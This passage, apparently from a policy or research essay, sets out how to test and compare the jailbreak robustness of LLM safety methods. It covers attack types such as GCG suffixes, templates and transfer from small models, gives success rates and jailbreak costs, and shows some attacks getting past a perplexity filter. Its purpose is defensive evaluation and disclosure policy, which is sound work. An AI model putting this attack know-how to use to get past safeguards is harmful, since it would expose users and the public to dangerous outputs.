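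Robustness depends on how much computation the most efficient attack needs, but testers only know the most efficient attack they have tried. When Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, GCG needed 20 times as much computation to succeed on half the goals against the larger model as against the smaller one. Template attacks needed only 2.8 times as much. An attacker who can choose will use templates, so the GCG result is weak evidence of how much safer the larger model is. Attackers can also develop attacks on a small model and use them against a larger one. Suffixes built on the 0.5-billion model succeeded 15 percent of the time on the much larger Qwen3-8B, although further searching on the small model hardly raised that rate.

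Measuring attacks by computation also leaves out labour. A person who breaks a model by chatting with it for half an hour uses very little computation, and adaptive attacks depend heavily on skilled people. The cost of finding an attack also differs from the cost of using it. If a universal jailbreak cost $14,000 to find and a thousand people then shared it, the cost would be $14 per person.

### Matching the attacker to the deployment

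Which attacks matter depends on the product. Schwinn and Geisler treat embedding attacks as a realistic threat mainly for open models, and GovAI's proposal to report results separately for each way of deploying a model rests on a similar idea. Davies reports that robustness varies a lot with the attacker's access, so a single figure can be wrong for every product that uses the model. AISI combines safeguard tests with threat modelling and tests of dangerous capabilities to estimate overall risk. A company that serves its model only through a chat window could sensibly choose a method that fails under embedding attacks, provided the method does better against everything a chat user can try.

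The main weakness of testing only against realistic attacks is that the developer usually chooses the attacker and benefits from choosing a weak one. Deployments also change. A company may later publish the weights, or someone may steal them, and other companies may adopt the training method for products that face different attackers. Even an unrealistic attack can be worth running, because it may reveal that the realistic attacks failed only because they searched poorly.

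### A common floor

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI think it is hard to decide how robust a model should be, because attackers vary and look for the weakest point, but much easier to set a minimum. They say a company can reasonably be expected to stop easily available attacks that its competitors already stop. A shared minimum also helps when a malicious user refused by one model tries another, a problem no company can solve alone. In FAR.AI's test, finding a universal jailbreak in Grok's weakest domain cost an estimated $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. MLCommons' shared benchmark has similar advantages, since anyone can compare the scores and no developer chooses the attacks.

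A minimum standard can't rank the methods that pass it, though, and developers may train for the test. Timm and colleagues expect companies to have blocked widely shared prompts, so they rebuild the underlying techniques as new prompts and plan to revise the standard periodically. This makes the test harder to memorise, but none of its attacks adapt to the model being tested.

### Secrecy, cost and equal effort

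Some of this disagreement disappears once the purpose of testing is clear. A regulator who wants to find negligent companies can use a common minimum standard, and a researcher who claims to have solved jailbreaking should test the defense against a fully informed attacker. But two disagreements remain when the purpose is to compare training methods.

One question is whether secrecy and the work needed to break a defence count as security. Nasr and colleagues count neither, unless breaking the defence would take more computation than anyone can realistically obtain. Ehghaghi and colleagues count the work, but they too follow the tradition of assuming that attackers know the design. Evaluators who match the attacker to the deployment can count both, because hidden weights do protect a real product. For comparing methods, it seems best to leave out secrecy, which a company can add to almost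 any method, and count the work, since one method may take ten times as much to break as another. The estimate of that work needs a date, because a better attack could suddenly reduce it.

Researchers also disagree about whether testers can put equal effort into attacking different methods. Even when a fixed test uses identical prompts for every method, those prompts may suit one method's weaknesses better than another's. Adaptive attacks have to differ between methods, and Nasr and colleagues chose different types for different defences. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* objects that choosing attacks to suit particular defences introduces its own bias, because the choice can look like cherry-picking.

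Equal hours don't fully solve the problem. A team that has spent years on gradient search will get more from a week against a method vulnerable to it than from a week against one that only skillfully written stories can break. Testers could instead keep attacking each method until further work stops helping, but a search can also stall because of gradient masking. Testers probably can't make the effort perfectly equal, but they can make it equal enough to trust a 35-point gap, though perhaps not a 5-point one.

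### A protocol for comparing two methods

None of the four approaches is a complete procedure for comparing training methods, but their best parts can be combined into one.

Before testing, the developer specifies the attacker's knowledge, access, feedback and budget at each level. A typical series starts with an attacker who only transfers prompts from other models, then moves to one who also knows the base model and the published design, and ends with one who knows everything about the method and adapts to it. The top level should be the strongest attacker the model is likely to face. For a method that others may use in open models, this is an attacker who has the weights. The developer also decides in advance on the goals, the judge and how small a difference counts as negligible, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results.

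Next, the developer trains both versions from the same base model. The methods need data in different forms, but all of it can be built from the same harmful and harmless requests, and each method should get the same amount of computation for choosing its settings. Training each version several times shows how much the results depend on chance. The developer then adjusts the versions until they answer about the same share of harmless requests and score about equally on tests of general ability. If this isn't possible, the developer should say that the comparison is between two combinations of safety and usefulness.

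Testers then get the full design of every method, including code and a description of the training data. Each method's inventors should add a note on how they would try to break it. Nasr and colleagues recommend that researchers attack their own defences by hand, since they are often best placed to find the weaknesses.

The tests at each level of attacker knowledge should include every attack from the levels below. Testers should also run every attack they build for one method against the other. This partly corrects for uneven effort, because a trick that testers find on one method gets tried on both. Two teams can divide their time equally between the methods and work on them in opposite orders, so that neither method always faces the more practised attackers.

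The models being compared must also get the same query budget. In *CASCADE*, harmful requests with no jailbreak succeeded against Vicuna on 58 percent of goals with five tries per goal, 83 percent with 15 and 98 percent with 80. A developer who allowed 80 tries against a rival's model and five against their own could show a large lead in robustness without using any jailbreak.

Before comparing results, testers should check for signs of gradient masking, such as an attack success rate that falls when the attacker gets more access. If they find one, they should improve the attack and rerun it.

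The developer then reports the worst-case attack success rate at each level of attacker knowledge, with confidence intervals, and shows how success rises with queries, computation and hours of work. These curves matter most when both methods eventually fail. The developer should also publish the results of a manual check of the judge, and list which goals each attack achieved against each method to allow a paired comparison.

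Outside testers should repeat at least the top level. This is easier if they have the code and trained models. Schwinn and Geisler say that Zou and colleagues' release of both considerably reduced the work of testing circuit breakers. For closed models, the company should give testers accounts on which the safeguards don't change. *CASCADE* points out that companies may apply stricter filters to accounts that repeatedly break the rules, so the same attack can face a different defence from one day to the next.

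Finally, the claim should have an expiry date. Six months seems a reasonable starting point, though no experiment establishes the right period. The claim should lapse sooner if someone publishes an attack that changes the ranking. AISI recommends monitoring risk continuously after release, for example through repeated evaluation or a bounty for jailbreaks. This would also show when a comparison needs redoing.

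### The decision rule

Method A is more robust than method B only if A is no worse at every level of attacker knowledge up to the declared attacker's and clearly better at one or more. Otherwise, the developer has to name the attacker against whom the claim holds.

"No worse" needs a tolerance, because no finite test can show that two rates are exactly equal. Let d(k) be A's worst-case success rate at level k minus B's, and let SE(k) be its standard error. The upper end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval is

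U(k) = d(k) + 1.645 × SE(k)

With a tolerance of t points, A is more robust than B up to level K if

U(k) < t for every k from 1 to K, and U(k) < 0 for at least one k

(With several levels, the second condition needs a stricter threshold, because each level is another chance for a lucky result.)

A small test will often fail to establish the first condition even when the methods are identical. If the true attack success rate is 25 percent against both, an unpaired test needs about 930 goals for an 80 percent chance of meeting a 5-point tolerance, and about 230 for a 10-point tolerance. HarmBench has 510 goals. Pairing the results goal by goal reduces the number needed, sometimes by a lot.

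The following table is an invented example, with worst-case success rates in percent for three methods.

| Method | Transferred attacks | Gray-box attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 30 | 85 |
| B | 15 | 28 | 50 |
| C | 20 | 45 | 90 |

A and B each do better than C at every level of attacker knowledge. With 1,000 goals, the interval for even the smallest lead, 5 points, excludes zero, so a developer can call both A and B more robust than C and drop C without knowing who will attack. With only 100 goals, the interval for B's 5-point lead over C under transferred attacks would extend to almost 4 points in C's favour, and the claim that B is more robust than C would fail a 3-point tolerance.

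A is 11 points better under transferred attacks, B is 35 points better under adaptive attacks, and they nearly tie in the gray-box test. The developer can claim that A is more robust against transferred attacks or that B is more robust against adaptive attacks, but not that either is more robust overall.

Even if the declared attacker is limited to the gray-box level, whether A passes still depends on the tolerance. With 1,000 goals, A's 2-point deficit could plausibly be as large as 5.3 points, so A would fail with a tolerance of 3 points and pass with a tolerance of 6. The developer must therefore choose the tolerance in advance.

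Someone still has to decide which one to deploy. If a share w of attacks is adaptive and the rest are transferred, A and B let through the same proportion when

4(1 − w) + 85w = 15(1 − w) + 50w

which gives w = 11/46, or about 24 percent. Below that, A lets fewer attacks through. But adaptive attackers may do more harm per success than people who copy prompts, which would lower the threshold, and once somebody publishes an adaptive attack, everyone can copy it. A developer who is unsure of w has good reason to prefer B, whose worst result is much less bad.

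The same rule applies to types of harm. Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 with their expert's attacks. The number of universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to zero on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains. It would be fair to call Grok 4.5 more robust against these attacks in biology, but misleading to call it more robust overall.

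### Testing CASCADE against the protocol

*CASCADE*, a 2026 study by researchers at the National University of Singapore, is a good example of a controlled comparison. It covers 19 attacks and 15 defences. The defences either filter the input or output or change the prompt. The researchers left out safety training because it requires access to the weights and a lot of computation, so the study can't rank training methods. Its design can still be compared with the protocol.

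The study first ran the attacks on six undefended models and chose five attacks that worked well. It then tested the defences against those five on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, using 100 harmful requests.

| Part of the protocol | What the *CASCADE* researchers did |
|---|---|
| Attacker stated in advance | Text access only, with each attempt a single prompt |
| Same base model | Yes |
| Equal usefulness | Measured it and dropped the worst combinations, but didn't equalise it |
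| Attackers who know the defences | None |
| Nested levels of attacker | One level only |
| Equal budgets | Yes, between 5 and 80 queries depending on the type of attack |
| Main summary | Average reduction in attack success |
| Confidence intervals | None in the main tables |
| Judge checked by hand | Yes, with 82 percent accuracy on undefended models and 90 percent on defended ones |

The controls make the comparison much fairer than one assembled from separate papers. They also reveal a reversal between two simple filters. One blocks text that a language model finds improbable, and the other, Prompt Guard 2, is a classifier trained to recognise attacks. On GPT-3.5, a template and suffix taken from Andriushchenko and colleagues got past the improbable-text filter on every goal and never got past Prompt Guard. For DSN, another attack that adds a suffix, the success rates were 2 and 71 percent.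 The attacker knew nothing about either filter in either test. (The study calls the first attack "Adaptive", but nobody adapted it to these defences.)

Averages hide some differences that matter to a buyer. The two filters together reduced attack success by 70 percent on average, as did a larger filter, gpt-oss-safeguard. But the most successful attack, which uses a language model to rewrite requests, succeeded on 87 percent of goals against the pair on GPT-3.5 and 64 percent against the larger filter. Reporting worst-case rates would have made this difference obvious.

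The biggest gap is that the study tests no attack designed for a particular defence. The researchers acknowledge that using undefended models to choose attacks may miss such attacks, but say that running every attack against every defence would take too many resources. As a compromise, testers could keep the protocol's five common attacks and spend a fixed number of hours adapting attacks to each finalist. As it stands, the study can support the claim that one combination of filters is better against known single-prompt attacks. Its three recommended combinations also cut attack success by 85 to 100 percent on two newer models with mostly new requests, which makes that limited claim more convincing.

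### Cost and small labs

Many university groups have enough computing power to run the automated part of the protocol. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' study, one run of GCG on 200 goals took 3 to 10 hours on a single GPU, and a run of PAIR or the templates took up to an hour. Comparing two methods with all three attacks and ten repetitions would therefore take roughly 80 to 240 GPU-hours. The whole *CASCADE* study took about 2,200. But a GCG search of standard length could take around 50 times as long as those short GCG runs.

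Skilled testers are harder to find than GPUs. A small lab can save testers' time by running the cheapest tests first, because a single clear loss at any level of attacker knowledge rules out an unqualified claim of "more robust". If A does clearly worse than B against old templates, the lab can reject the claim that A is more robust overall without hiring experts.

A lab that can't afford adaptive testing can still publish a useful result if it names the attacker it tested. The claim "more robust against transferred GCG suffixes" is less impressive than "more robust", but other groups can build on it. If regulators required the full protocol for every paper or small product, large companies would gain an advantage that has little to do with safety.

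### Handling and disclosing successful attacks

A good test produces working attack prompts and dangerous replies. *CASCADE* kept harmful replies private and reported its findings to the models' developers. Timm and colleagues gave complete transcripts only to the companies affected. But secrecy makes the results harder to check. Nasr and colleagues argue that withholding attack methods would be more dangerous than publishing them, because without them developers would deploy defences that only appear to work.

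Testers comparing training methods can usually publish the type of attack, the resources it required and the goals it achieved, without the prompts or replies. An independent tester can check the prompts under a confidentiality agreement. Withholding the prompts and replies is especially important for open models, because a developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

Outsiders who find an attack often have nobody suitable to tell. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign agreements that can stop them from discussing a jailbreak even after it is fixed. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper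 sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated response.

These agreements can keep an outdated ranking in use. If a tester finds that a new attack breaks method A far more easily than method B but can't say so, A's developer can continue to advertise the old result. Developers also grade the reports about their own models, usually by criteria outsiders can't see, and have a reason to play down serious ones.

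Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that confidentiality agreements should cover full prompts and harmful replies. They want researchers to be free to describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a deadline, and to alert governments and other affected companies. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modeled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. The clearinghouse would grade reports, notify every affected company at once and publish how long repairs take. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so he may have an interest in more outside testing, but the software precedent is a good argument on its own.

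Google objects that jailbreaks differ from ordinary software bugs because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Even if Google is right about the harder cases, a slow repair is a reason to extend the embargo, and developers should still have a way to receive the report.

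There are some signs of change. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no confidentiality agreement and lets researchers publish once they have agreed on the timing. Anthropic has also proposed a scale for jailbreak severity, since developers and governments lack a shared one. CNAS, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to collect reports centrally and assess their severity (CNAS, 2026). People could also use any of these channels to report that a published comparison of methods is out of date.

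### What labs and regulators can each use

A lab choosing a training method for its own model can use the whole protocol because it has the base model, the data and staff who know the designs. It can train small versions with each method before paying for a large one, and it can benefit without publishing anything. It is most likely to skip the outside testers and the expiry date, because both can overturn a decision it has already made.

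A regulator would struggle to justify making a company train a second large model for comparison. It can more easily require companies to state what kind of attacker they tested against, what the testers knew and how long they had, and to let outsiders repeat the hardest tests. A fixed set of required tests also suits regulation because officials can check it easily and apply it to everyone. This set should be only a minimum, and the regulator should update it often, or companies will optimise for it.

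A regulator could require the full comparison when a company relies on comparing two models, such as when it advertises a new model as "more robust" than its last, or asks for lighter testing under the EU's Code because the new model is at least as safe. Both models already exist in these cases, and the company would have to give testers both designs and the same amount of time to attack each model. A company that didn't want to pay for this could still describe its results, as long as it said which attacker it tested against.
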